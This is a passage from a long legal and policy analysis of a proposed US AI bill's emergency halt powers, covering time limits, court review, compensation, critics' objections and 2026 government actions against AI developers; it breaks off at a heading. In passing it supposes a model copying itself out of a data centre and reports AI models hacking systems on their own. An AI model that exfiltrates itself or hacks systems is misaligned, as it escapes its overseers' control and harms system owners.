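The 2024 bill probably had no equivalent provision for compensation. The Center for AI Policy's *Release* (2024) lists emergency powers and criminal liability among the key provisions but not compensation, and Mowshowitz's summary of the emergency section does not mention it either. Neither document is a complete account of the bill, so it could have had a compensation clause that both omit. The Gladstone plan did include a right to sue.

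Without a clause of this kind, companies would have to rely on the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. The Supreme Court's decisions suggest that the protection would be patchy:

- *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951): the government had taken over a coal mine to prevent a strike, and had to compensate the owner. A company whose data centre officials occupied could cite this case.
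- *United States v. Caltex* (1952): the army had destroyed an oil terminal in Manila to keep it from the advancing Japanese, and owed nothing. Government lawyers would cite this if officials destroyed equipment to contain an AI system.
- *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002): a 32-month moratorium on building was not automatically a taking. An AI developer told to wait two months would have a weak claim.

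A written right to compensation would therefore matter most for plain stop orders and moratoria, where the Constitution provides the least compensation. It might also make officials more willing to act early, because they could order a halt on uncertain evidence without ruining a company that turned out to be blameless. But it could make them hesitate if the payments came from their own agency's budget.

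### What an order could not reach

A halt order works on people, buildings and companies that the government can find. Once a developer has published a model's weights, thousands of people may hold copies, and ordering the developer to withdraw the weights would not delete those copies. Officials could still order American hosting companies to stop offering the model and could restrict the chips needed to run a very large one, but these measures would not stop people from running a copy they already have if the model is small enough for a laptop.

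CAIP's bill directs permit reviewers to consider that an open source system might be "difficult or impossible to remove from the market" if it later proves dangerous. It also requires them to weigh the benefits of open development and forbids automatic refusals. Mowshowitz thought this compromise made no sense. The bill lists eight considerations for a deployment permit, including plans to trace a system, to prevent dangerous modifications, and to monitor it and shut it down if necessary. By his count, a model with open weights would fail five of them, so he concluded that a high-concern model with open weights had to be illegal. A commenter on *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived* also wanted a stronger stand against dangerous open-weight models.

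Mowshowitz is right about emergencies. An official can stop an open-weight release before publication but not after, so any protection has to come from the permit decision. Reviewers should therefore judge as though nobody could correct a mistake later. This does not prove that every such release should be illegal, because reviewers might still reasonably judge some high-concern models safe enough to publish.

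Chilson claimed that open source projects would have to track every user and ensure that each had a "legitimate, pro-social interest". Green-Lowe called this false, and pointed to an exemption from application fees and a duty on regulators to treat open projects fairly. Neither provision directly addresses whether projects would have to track or vet users. By Mowshowitz's account, knowing customers' real identities is one of the factors that reviewers score, so Chilson exaggerated by calling it a requirement. Even a project that kept a list of its users could only tell officials who had downloaded the model, and those people might have shared it with others.

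Training could also escape a halt order if it had no single location, because marshals would have no building to enter. Robins pointed to research from Google suggesting that a developer could train a frontier model without amassing specialised chips, "SETI style", after the project that searched for alien radio signals using volunteers' home computers. Mowshowitz took the worry seriously but expected the method to remain inefficient, and hard to scale to dangerous models, for some time. Robins saw another gap in models that are built for a narrow task but pick up broad abilities. A model built to predict supply and demand, for example, might do so best by forecasting the future of the whole world. The 2025 redraft would widen this gap because it exempts narrow AI.

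The longest objection from readers was about AI development abroad. One commenter on *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived* complained that the bill seemed to treat America as the only place with "real computers", and asked where the diplomacy was. The commenter noted that Russia developed drugs without the American drug regulator, and that France built a large nuclear industry without the American nuclear regulator. If AI could cause human extinction, the commenter argued, a stop in one country would mostly change which country was to blame. Another reader replied that it is still better not to be the one who kills everyone, and that many countries would follow America's example, though the first commenter doubted that North Korea would.

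By 2026 the objection to a pause by the United States alone had become harder to dismiss. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* notes that Chinese companies already produce models near the frontier. If only the United States paused, Chinese models would catch up and eventually overtake American ones, and the danger from rogue AI might not fall.

Foreign competition is a strong argument against a long general moratorium, but a much weaker one against a targeted halt. If an American company loses control of a particular system in Virginia, shutting it down removes that danger regardless of what anyone is building in Shanghai. A pause of a few weeks to investigate would also reduce the American lead only slightly. If Congress wrote the law to apply abroad, an order could require an American company to switch off its own data centre in another country or face prosecution at home, but marshals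 could not enter the building without the host government's consent.

The two main proposals LawAI describes for China are to slow its AI development, for example by restricting chip exports, or to make a deal. A domestic halt power can't do either, but it would matter to a deal because an American negotiator who offered a mutual pause would need a legal way to make American companies comply.

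## How long could a stop last, and who could review or end it?

Under the 2024 CAIP bill, the Administrator could most likely halt AI work for two months before needing the President's approval. A presidential emergency could last up to a year, and only Congress could extend it. The bill does not appear to guarantee a prompt hearing to a company that receives an emergency order. The company could probably sue, but it would have to stop work while it waited for a judge.

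The one-year limit comes from Mowshowitz's summary in *RTFB*, and the two-month limit from Green-Lowe's letter to Reason. They would fit together as follows if the Administrator halted all frontier training on 1 March 2027:

| Date | What happens | What could keep the stop going |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The Administrator orders the stop | Nothing more is necessary until May |
| 1 May 2027 | The order lapses unless the President has approved it | A presidential emergency, for up to a year |
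| 1 May 2028 | The emergency ends | An act of Congress |

On these dates, the stop could last 14 months without a vote in Congress. That assumes the year begins when the President declares the emergency. If it began with the Administrator's order, the total would be 12 months.

Green-Lowe referred to presidential "approval", while Mowshowitz described a declaration of emergency. These may be the same act. If they are not, a President could approve the Administrator's halt without declaring an emergency, and Green-Lowe did not specify how long the halt could then last.

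### Two months or six

Chilson wrote in *Reason* that the limit on the Administrator's own power was six months. Green-Lowe replied that it was two months, but neither quoted the clause.

Both numbers could still come from the same text. Suppose an order could last six months in total but lapsed after two unless the President approved it. Green-Lowe would then have described the Administrator's power correctly but left out how long a stop could last with approval. Chilson would have cited a real limit but wrongly attributed it to the Administrator, since the last four months would depend on the President. Three two-month orders in a row would also add up to six months, if the Administrator could issue a new one each time the last lapsed. But nothing would then prevent a fourth, so renewal doesn't explain why Chilson settled on six.

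Two months is the better-supported figure for how long a stop ordered by the Administrator alone could last. Green-Lowe wrote and edited the bill, and he was publicly correcting one specific number. If he had been wrong, Chilson could have embarrassed him by quoting the text. Green-Lowe had a motive to make the power sound small, but Chilson had the opposite motive, and his article overstates at least one other provision, on congressional review.

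For the developer renting 20,000 chips, a 60-day stop would cost about $58 million in rent, and a six-month stop about $175 million. Two months also suits the emergencies Green-Lowe had in mind, which would unfold over days or weeks, and it nearly matches the time the agency has to review a permit application. If the Administrator halted a surprising training run and reclassified the system as high concern, a developer who applied for a permit at once could expect a decision at about the time the stop lapsed.

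Automatic expiry protects companies from an official who neglects to lift an order. But an order halting a dangerous system could also lapse because the President was distracted or preferred not to take a position. The developer could then restart training in the third month without anyone having decided that it was safe.

### After the first year

A year is also the standard term of a national emergency in American law, but the President can renew one by giving notice. Presidents have been renewing Jimmy Carter's November 1979 emergency over Iran for more than four decades. Congress can end an emergency early, but only with the President's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. In 2019, both houses voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and the House failed to override the veto.

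At the end of the year, CAIP's bill would shift the burden from a stop's opponents to its supporters, who would have to get a law through Congress to continue it. This is probably the most effective limit in the emergency section, but Congress might fail to act even if the danger was still there. Mowshowitz doubted that Congress could keep up with AI threats in detail, though voting on whether to continue an emergency is much simpler than writing technical rules.

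Officials may also be able to get around the limit. Mowshowitz mentions nothing that would prevent a President from letting an emergency expire and declaring another over the same risk, or an Administrator from reissuing a lapsed order. A court might treat either as evasion, especially if the facts had not changed. CAIP could have addressed this by requiring new evidence for a second order.

During the year, Congress could end the emergency only by passing a law that the President signed or that survived a veto. Congress's other means of control is the budget, but Chilson objected in Reason that the agency would be funded by its own fines and fees, which would limit that control and give the agency a reason to levy more of them. The arrangement is probably lawful, since in May 2024 the Supreme Court upheld the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding, which also comes from outside the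 annual budget. The agency might, however, have a financial reason to avoid a long general moratorium, because it would reduce the number of permit applications and the income from their fees.

Mowshowitz sees the next election as the democratic check on a President's power to shut down an AI project. That check is weak for an emergency of this length, because a President could declare one after taking office and have it expire long before the next election.

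### Appeals and the courts

The bill's appeal route covers permit decisions, which go first to an agency board with a fixed membership and then to the courts. A company whose permit the government suspended in an emergency might argue that the route also covers suspensions. A medium-concern developer could not make that argument, because it has no permit.

| Decision | Appeals board | Courts | Congress |
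|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of a permit | Yes | Yes, after the board | Only by passing a law |
| New rule | No sign of a role | Yes, with a special test for stricter rules | Can overturn it by joint resolution |
| Administrator's emergency order | Unclear | Probably, under general administrative law | Only by passing a law |
| Presidential emergency | No sign of a role | Narrow grounds only | Must act to extend it beyond a year |

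The table might need an exception for a general moratorium from the Administrator. Such a moratorium would apply to a whole industry, as a rule does, so Congress might also be able to overturn it by joint resolution. Congress could not overturn an order to a single company this way, because the Congressional Review Act excludes rules that apply only to particular parties.

None of Mowshowitz, Chilson or Green-Lowe mentions a hearing for the recipient of an emergency order, or a deadline for a court to rule on one. Green-Lowe's omission is the most telling because he was defending the emergency powers against a charge of excess, and a guaranteed hearing would have been a good answer, though his letter was short. In aviation law, by contrast, a pilot under an emergency order can ask the National Transportation Safety Board to decide whether an emergency exists. The board must answer within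 five days and decide the whole appeal within 60 days of learning of the emergency. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a later blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would make emergency authority "subject to prompt judicial review".

Without a special route to court, a halted company would rely on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which lets people harmed by a federal agency ask a court to set its action aside. The company would first seek a temporary injunction, which a judge can grant within days. It would have to show, among other things, that it was likely to win and that lifting the halt would serve the public interest, which would be difficult. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted limits that a lower court had put on naval sonar training to protect whales, partly because senior officers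 had testified that the training was vital. A judge who hears from an Administrator that a model could help to make a pathogen would probably be at least as cautious about lifting the halt.

Courts can still move quickly when the stakes are high. President Truman seized the country's steel mills in April 1952, and the Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days later, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*. A case decided that quickly would finish just before a two-month halt expired. But Truman lost largely because no statute authorised the seizure, whereas CAIP's bill would provide statutory authority for a halt.

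The Constitution might require the hearing that CAIP apparently left out. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a harness-racing trainer after one of his horses failed a drug test. The Supreme Court held that the state could suspend him without a prior hearing but had to offer a prompt one afterwards. A company could argue that it has the same right when its permit is suspended, but it would still have to litigate how soon "prompt" is and could lose weeks doing so.

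Judges would have less power to review the President's role. The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the President is not an "agency" under the 1946 Act, and in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) that courts cannot review how a President uses discretion granted by statute. A company could still argue that the President had exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution. The first argument would rarely succeed if the declaration requires only a national security risk, as in Mowshowitz's account. So a company would have its best chance in court during the first two months, before the President took over.

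Ignoring the order and arguing at trial that it was flawed would be reckless, because defiance carries 10 to 25 years in prison. Waiting for an appeals court might not work either, because the order could expire first, and courts normally dismiss a case once the dispute is over. They make an exception for disputes that are likely to recur and always end before courts can finish reviewing them, and a two-month order might qualify.

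### Rules that could outlast an order

The rule-making provisions in section 6 could turn a temporary stop into a lasting one, because a rule, unlike an emergency order, stays in force until somebody changes it. An Administrator could halt a training run in March and have a rule in place by May that requires a permit for the run.

When the bill appeared, Chilson singled out six paragraphs of that section, arguing that they were an attempt to "route around any potential checks from Congress or the courts". Mowshowitz had skipped section 6 on his first reading and relied on a summary from Gemini, Google's AI model. He then went back to answer Chilson paragraph by paragraph, and conceded some of the points.

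The bill lets the Administrator waive the Congressional Review Act's 60-day waiting period, but Congress keeps its power to overturn the rule. In *Reason*, Chilson overstated this clause by listing an exemption from the Act among the bill's "tricks". Existing law already lets any agency skip the waiting period when it has good cause to dispense with public notice and comment.

Mowshowitz thought it reasonable that the agency could stop an activity first and face challenges later. He also believed that a court could review the Administrator's finding of a major security risk, but he was probably wrong. The Congressional Review Act bars courts from reviewing determinations made under it, and CAIP's clause describes the waiver as one. A company could challenge the rule itself, but probably not the decision to speed it up.

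Congress's power to overturn a rule is also limited because the President can veto the resolution, and would usually do so if his or her own appointee had issued the rule. Before 2017, Congress had successfully used the Congressional Review Act only once, in 2001, to overturn a workplace safety rule issued by the previous administration.

Agencies normally publish a proposed rule and give the public time to comment. A reader of *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived* complained about the bill's shortened notice period, calling it "really wild".

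When Congress overturns a rule, the agency may not issue another that is "substantially the same" unless a later law authorises it. The statute does not define that phrase, so CAIP's bill supplies a 20 percent test, under which a new rule counts as different if its thresholds or consequences change by that much. An Administrator could thus replace a $1 million penalty with one of $1.2 million and put the new rule into force at once under the waiver, and Congress would have to start again to overturn it.

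Mowshowitz sided with Chilson here. He accepted that two similar-looking rules might differ in substance because AI changes quickly, but he called the 20 percent version "clearly shenanigans". He suggested instead requiring an agency to flag any new rule that might resemble a rejected one. Congress could then send it back as already rejected, or accept it if a small change had met the objection or an election had changed the majority.

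The wording is even looser than he suggested, because it requires a 20 percent difference from "a previously disapproved rule", not from all of them. Suppose Congress rejected a benchmark threshold of 70 percent and then one of 56 percent. Read literally, the clause would let the Administrator go back to 70, because 70 is 25 percent higher than 56. A court would probably reject that reading, but more careful drafting would have ruled it out.

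Chilson saw the requirement that courts have "clear and convincing evidence" against a stricter rule as an attempt to limit what judges could do. Mowshowitz also disliked it. His instinct was that a judge would laugh at it, and he was surprised when Gemini predicted that courts would respect it. His only defense of the requirement was that it was narrow, and he thought a court would strike down a rule that went too far anyway.

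He was right that the clause is narrow, but it removes an important protection where it applies. Courts can ordinarily overturn a rule as arbitrary if the agency ignored the evidence or failed to explain its decision. If the Administrator lowered a benchmark threshold from 80 percent to 40 without giving a reason, a judge applying the ordinary test would send the rule back. Under CAIP's test, a company challenging the rule would have to prove that restoring the old threshold was safe, or persuade the judge that an unexplained rule exceeds the Administrator's authority.

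That second ground probably gives judges more freedom than CAIP intended. Whether an official has exceeded a power is a question of law, which courts do not normally decide by a standard of evidence. In June 2024, after CAIP had published the bill, the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that judges must decide for themselves whether an agency has acted within its authority. A judge who disliked a rule could rely on the second ground and give the evidence standard little weight.

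In Reason, Chilson also objected to the one-way ratchet as a way of binding future administrations. A new President could appoint a more permissive Administrator, who would still inherit the strict rules and need to justify relaxing them. Mowshowitz noticed a similar bias toward strictness in another provision, which would require the Administrator to review the thresholds for high-concern systems by 1 September each year and fix any that were inadequate. He thought the Administrator should also check whether each threshold was still necessary.

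Under the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court expects clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance. The Court relied on the doctrine in 2022 to limit the Environmental Protection Agency's power over greenhouse gases from power stations. CAIP's bill addresses this by stating that Congress intends to delegate authority over major security risks using "any and all of the methods described in this Act". That statement would make it harder for a company fighting a moratorium to argue that Congress never meant to allow anything so drastic.

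Mowshowitz admitted that this language ought to make readers uncomfortable. But he thought somebody had to make detailed decisions about future AI systems, and that going back to Congress for each one would not work. He wanted the agency to have broad discretion over temporary barriers, with enough congressional oversight to correct overreach or capture by insiders. That division of power is sensible for emergency orders, which expire. Section 6 gives the agency nearly as much freedom over permanent rules, where it needs that freedom less.

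### The severability clause

CAIP's severability clause begins with the warning about gaps in enforcement. Like most such clauses, it then preserves the rest of the Act if a court strikes down one part, but it makes an exception where that would be "counterproductive" for reducing major security risks. In the last part, CAIP asks courts to amend an unconstitutional provision rather than strike it, so that it reduces those risks as far as the Constitution permits.

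Matt Mittelsteadt, a technology policy researcher, read this clause as almost literally a claim that "AI is too scary to follow the constitution". In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz wrote that the clause had also looked bad to him at first, but that he changed his mind after reading it more closely. He found the warning factually plausible. He considered the middle part weaker than a standard severability clause, because it would sometimes make a court strike down more of the law, and he thought asking judges to repair a provision was good practice.

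Mowshowitz's example was the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. In 2012, the Supreme Court upheld the law's requirement to buy insurance because it considered the penalty a tax. Mowshowitz argued that if the Court had decided otherwise, it would have been better for judges to turn the penalty into a tax than to strike down the provision, since Congress could always change the law again. He acknowledged that American law does not allow this by default, and that he might have misunderstood what Congress can delegate.

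Mittelsteadt's objection is unfair because the text requires courts to stay within the Constitution. But Mowshowitz was too generous about having courts repair the law. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court severed one part of an internet indecency law but refused to rewrite the law to make it constitutional. Judges see writing laws as Congress's job, so they would probably ignore an invitation to do it themselves.

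The middle part raises a different difficulty. Suppose a court struck down the penalties for training without a permit but left the permit system standing. Careful developers would still apply for permits and wait, while reckless ones would train without them. Under CAIP's clause, a judge with no expertise in AI would have to decide whether the remaining law was worse than having no permit system.

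For emergency orders, the clause might matter most if a court found the lack of a prompt hearing unconstitutional. Under the usual approach, the judge could bar the government from using the power without a hearing. CAIP's wording would encourage the judge to go further and set a deadline and procedure for the hearing. A halted company might welcome that result as much as the agency would. Congress could avoid this problem by requiring a prompt hearing in the bill.

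### Duration and review in the 2025 bill

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) announced "specific procedures" for emergencies in its 2025 redraft, but the announcement gives no time limit for an order and names no court or board to review one. It is unclear from the announcement whether CAIP kept the two-month and one-year limits or added a hearing. The announcement also does not mention the 20 percent test or the special standard for courts. Green-Lowe described the redraft as relying less on administrative law, which suggests that CAIP may have cut some of this material.

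Compensation for innocent parties is the one announced change that clearly affects review. Deciding who was innocent would mean examining why the government acted. A claim for money also survives the end of an order, so a company could have its case heard months after the halt lapsed. This would not restart a training run any sooner, but officials would know that they might have to defend their evidence.

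Under the redraft, a developer with a recent independent audit could show a judge on the first day of a halt that an outside expert had found its safeguards adequate. That evidence would be much less useful against a halt during training, because the audit takes place just before deployment.

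## How did critics receive the Center for AI Policy's emergency powers, and what was the reply?

Critics attacked the 2024 CAIP bill as unconstitutional, open to abuse and bad politics, while a sympathetic reader worried that it depended too much on officials being willing to use it. Only Chilson discussed the emergency clauses in detail; the others objected to the permit system or to the bill as a whole.

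Mowshowitz collected and answered most of the early reaction in *RTFB*. He quoted most of the critics but only paraphrased the commentator Jeremiah Johnson, whose argument may have been stronger than it appears in the paraphrase.

| Objection | Critic | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstitutional prior restraint | Will Duffield | Permit system |
| Invitation to abuse | Neil Chilson | Rule-making at first, later the emergency powers too |
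| Harm to the drafters' own cause | Jeremiah Johnson | Whole bill |
| Too weak, and dependent on willing officials | Jules Robins | Officials' discretion throughout the bill |

### Prior restraint

Duffield, of the libertarian Cato Institute, called the bill an "outlandish, unprecedented, and abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". A prior restraint blocks speech in advance, whereas most laws on speech punish the speaker afterwards. "System" refers to the bill's permits, which would require the developer of a high-concern model to get the agency's permission at several stages before the public could see any of the model's output.

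Mowshowitz replied mostly by complaining about the critic, Duffield. He had guessed that Duffield worked for Cato or Reason, and wrote that people in that role "cry wolf all the time". He wanted someone who could tell him which bills a court would reject outright and which were merely doubtful. That was reasonable, but it didn't answer the legal question.

The 2025 paper by Mark and Scher comes closer to what he asked for. It is not neutral, since Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a worldwide halt to frontier AI, but it concedes a good deal to the other side. It distinguishes a classic prior restraint, which bans publication outright, from an administrative one, which requires an agency's approval before release. Mark and Scher expect courts to allow administrative restraints on AI, including training permits, even if the First Amendment protects a model's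 development or output. One of their reasons is that an approval process gives aggrieved developers legal safeguards.

If they are right, Duffield was wrong about the permits, but he could have made a better argument against the emergency powers. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that film censors had to decide quickly and that, to ban a film, they had to go to court and get a prompt ruling. CAIP's permit process at least has a 60-day target and allows appeals. The emergency section apparently doesn't guarantee a hearing, so under *Freedman* the halt order would be harder to defend than the permit.

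The judge might not apply those requirements, because in 2002 the Supreme Court excused a Chicago park permit scheme that did not depend on what anyone wanted to say. Government lawyers would argue that a halt is similar because it depends on what a model can do rather than on the content of its output. That argument is persuasive for a model that breaks into computer networks, but less so for one that explains how to make a pathogen, because the danger there comes from the words themselves.

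The term "prior restraint" best fits a halt order that blocks the publication of research or model weights, though Mark and Scher doubt that weights count as speech at all. The government sometimes wins even when it tries to block publication. In 1979 a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on hydrogen bomb design, and the government dropped the case months later after similar information had appeared elsewhere. But a judge issued that order after hearing from the magazine, whereas an official would issue the order under CAIP's bill.

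An order to take a model offline falls in between. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects text that people produce with a language model, as an amplified form of their own speech. They also note that the Supreme Court has protected people's interest in receiving speech, even foreign propaganda. Users as well as the developer could therefore sue over a halt, though they might well lose. In January 2025 the Court accepted the government's national security reasons and upheld a law that would ban TikTok, a video service with about 170 million American users, unless its Chinese owner sold it.

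The phrase is least apt for an order to stop training. A training run has no audience, and most of it is arithmetic inside a data centre. Mark and Scher compare a model to a skyscraper, which is partly expressive, though the First Amendment does not protect its lift shafts and foundations. A developer's best answer would be that the government cannot silence a newspaper by cutting off its supplies. The Supreme Court accepted a version of that argument in 1983, when it struck down Minnesota's special tax on ink and paper. But Minnesota had singled out the press for reasons unrelated to danger. A court would see a halt on one unstable training run quite differently, unless the developer could show that officials disliked its opinions.

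### Abuse of the powers

Chilson first reacted in April 2024, calling the bill the most authoritarian piece of technology legislation he had read in his career. He reproduced a passage from the rule-making section, not the emergency section. By the summer, he was writing in Reason that the emergency powers were "dictatorial" and "unchecked".

"Unchecked" is wrong, since the powers would expire, whatever the exact dates. Much of the article is also guilt by association, bringing in the cryptocurrency fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried and even the Unabomber. But Chilson's worry does not depend on who wrote the bill. Every later President would inherit the bill's loosely worded powers, including some whom CAIP's staff would not have trusted with them.

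Officials could also abuse the permits. Mowshowitz noticed that reviewers would score an applicant's reputation, and he thought this could be a prelude to denying Elon Musk a permit or keeping newcomers out. This abuse could be harder to notice than abuse of the emergency powers, because a President has to announce an emergency, while a low reputation score might attract no attention.

Mowshowitz replied to criticism of the emergency powers by asking whether a President who decides that an AI system poses an imminent threat to human survival is supposed to ask Congress to pass a law. He called it "rather insane as an option" for a President to be unable to order a frontier project to shut down.

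He was not comfortable with his own answer. He wrote that he hated states of emergency, and he accepted the old warning that a government allowed to break the law in an emergency will create emergencies in order to break it. He reduced the bill to eleven core ideas and strongly agreed with seven, which did not include the emergency powers. He was less confident about those powers and the agency's broad discretion, but he could not think of anything better and invited readers to suggest an alternative.

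His question is a good reply to anyone who wants no emergency power at all. It is a much weaker reply to someone who would accept a narrower power, with a tighter trigger and a quick hearing. Chilson did not propose such a version, nor did Green-Lowe in his letter to Reason. Green-Lowe described the powers as "emergency backstops" and disputed how long they would last. Neither defender explained what would happen if a President declared an emergency in bad faith.

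### The government's disputes with Anthropic

In 2024 the argument was about hypothetical officials. In 2026 the Trump administration used other national security powers against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Anthropic sued.

The facts come mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree or be declared a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might expose the government to sabotage or spying. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to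 provide its services.

After Anthropic refused, President Trump and Hegseth ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military. The government said, in Lawfare's summary, that it distrusted the company and feared that undisclosed guardrails in its models could endanger troops and civilians.

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions:

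| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Early request to suspend the measures | Granted in March | Refused on 8 April |
| Final decision | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the government, 25 September, by 2 to 1 |
| Free speech | The government had retaliated unlawfully | Claim rejected |
| Due process | The government should have heard the company first | Claim rejected |
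| Evidence of a risk | Too thin to support the designation | Sufficient |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that officials had wanted to make an example of a critic, and wrote that invoking national security was "not a blank check". The officials did not act as though they feared sabotage. Hegseth had considered treating the company as essential to national security only days before he called it a threat, and his department kept negotiating with it afterwards.

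The appeals court majority thought the department had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, did not think the statute covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

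The appeal may not be over, because on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. That request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the judges to agree to it, because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Clearinghouse also lists the Cato Institute, Duffield's employer, among the groups that filed a brief for Anthropic. Cato was therefore at least consistent, and this time a federal judge found a First Amendment violation.

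The dispute over Anthropic's supply chain designation is good evidence of how officials use a loosely worded security power and how judges respond, and it supports Chilson more than his opponents. Unlike a halt order, the designation still let Anthropic train models and sell them to anyone outside the ban. But Lin found that a President and a cabinet secretary used the power to punish a company for its public statements. Even on the appeals court's view, they used it during a contract negotiation.

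Under CAIP's wording, a President would apparently need only an "AI-related national security risk", and Hegseth's complaint that he could not trust Anthropic would probably qualify. It would not easily qualify as an imminent major security risk, which the catch-all power requires. The government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The case is therefore a strong argument for requiring that the risk be imminent before the President can act.

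Anthropic's case also supports requiring written reasons. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum dated after two of the three actions Anthropic challenged, and Judge Lin could compare it with what officials had said and done at the time. CAIP's bill does not appear to require a written finding for a halt, so a judge reviewing one would have had less to compare with the officials' conduct.

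Lin's due process ruling leaves room for emergencies. She held that Anthropic was entitled to be heard beforehand partly because the government had shown no urgency. An Administrator could show urgency if a model were copying itself out of a data centre. In its April order, quoted in NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the appeals panel's list of "novel and difficult questions" included what kind of urgency justifies shortened procedures.

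A company could not count on the courts to act quickly. Lin suspended the California measures within about a month. The appeals court in Washington refused a suspension 36 days after the designation and decided the case 206 days after it. At those speeds, a two-month halt under CAIP's bill would have ended early in California but run its full course in Washington. When it refused the suspension, the appeals court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military technology during a war. A court would weigh much the same interests if a developer challenged a halt.

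The administration's export controls came closer to a halt order. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department applied them to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the company had to withdraw both from public access. Ten days earlier, the President had signed an executive order stating that nothing in the relevant section authorised mandatory licensing of AI models. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that other developers saw the controls as a warning and acted accordingly. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and launched it broadly only after the administration approved this in July.

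The Center, a liberal think tank and fierce critic of the administration, objects to the secrecy of the action against Mythos and the lack of legal limits on it. It imagines a President giving one political party early access to a new model before an election, or holding back one company's model while a rival company in which his family has invested sells its own. The Center does not claim that the action against Mythos was groundless. The model had alarming hacking abilities, and the Center concedes that another administration might have done the same.

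Yet the Center still wants Congress to consider giving the President a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Mowshowitz reached a similar position, and events in 2026 support part of his reasoning. He had warned against a government that acts anyway and calls it something else, and that year the administration used export law to stop public access to two frontier models, with no emergency AI statute in force. Green-Lowe's claim that the government has no legal authority to intervene in an AI emergency now looks too strong. Mark and Scher suggested in 2025 that existing emergency law might be enough to restrict a dangerous model.

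The defence of CAIP's bill is weaker in one respect, because a carefully limited power restrains officials only if they have to use it. Nothing in the accounts of the bill suggests that it would have stopped officials from using export controls or procurement law, so a President who found CAIP's time limits inconvenient could have kept using the older statutes. The Center's proposal avoids this by applying its safeguards "regardless of the authority used". A legislator who borrowed CAIP's emergency section would do well to add a similar clause.

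### Politics and the reception in Congress

In Mowshowitz's paraphrase, Johnson called the bill terrible and incompetent and thought it would only hurt the cause of regulating AI. Chilson made a similar prediction with more relish, writing that the proposal should slam shut the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians treat as respectable.

An extreme bill can hurt milder proposals, because opponents can quote it against them. Chilson did this within months, when his Reason article paired the Center for AI Policy's bill with California's SB 1047. Emergency powers are especially easy to quote, because a reader does not need to understand AI to dislike the idea of marshals seizing a building.

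Mowshowitz suspected that Johnson was announcing the failure in order to bring it about. To test the charge of incompetence, he gave the bill to an acquaintance with a record of political work outside AI, without sharing his own opinion. The acquaintance found it professionally drafted and called it "a very good v1". The main objection was that an existing agency could do the job, while a new one would need time to hire staff and start enforcing the law.

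That is a reasonable reply to the charge that the bill was "incompetent", though it comes from one anonymous reader whom Mowshowitz picked. It does not address the claim about political damage, because a well-drafted bill can still frighten people.

The record in Congress is a better test, and it is mixed. The bill had no sponsor in mid-2024, as Chilson pointed out. It almost certainly still had none by spring 2025, because Green-Lowe did not list one among the accomplishments in his fundraising post. He reported the smaller success of getting three congressional offices to accept CAIP's edits to their own bills, for example to strengthen a safety office or keep its officials financially independent. None of those bills passed, and he gave no example that involved emergency powers. He withheld the names of the offices, as Washington etiquette requires, so outsiders cannot check how much the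 edits mattered.

Green-Lowe's account does not suggest that the model bill made CAIP unwelcome. Congressional staff invited the group back to meet more senior colleagues, and some offices asked it for proposals, but the interest was in mandatory security audits. Green-Lowe thought any binding rule for American developers was already at the very edge of the Overton window. Congress had produced two long reports on AI, and by his count the words "existential" and "alignment" appeared only in two footnotes dismissing the risk.

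He had never expected quick success, so the lack of a sponsor after one year proves little. But the plan depended on an organisation that could keep working for longer, and CAIP ran out of money.

CAIP's redraft cut back the bureaucracy, much as Mowshowitz's acquaintance had advised, but kept the emergency powers. The group had apparently come to see the bureaucracy as the political problem, and either did not think the emergency powers were putting Republicans off or considered them too important to give up.

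Chilson's prediction has not held up, since members of Congress introduced two bills with emergency powers over AI in July 2026. By then Mythos had shown what a frontier model could do to computer security, and there had been several reports of AI models hacking systems on their own. Events like these probably did more than CAIP's bill, or any other model bill, to make lawmakers consider a halt power.

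### The complaint that the bill was too weak

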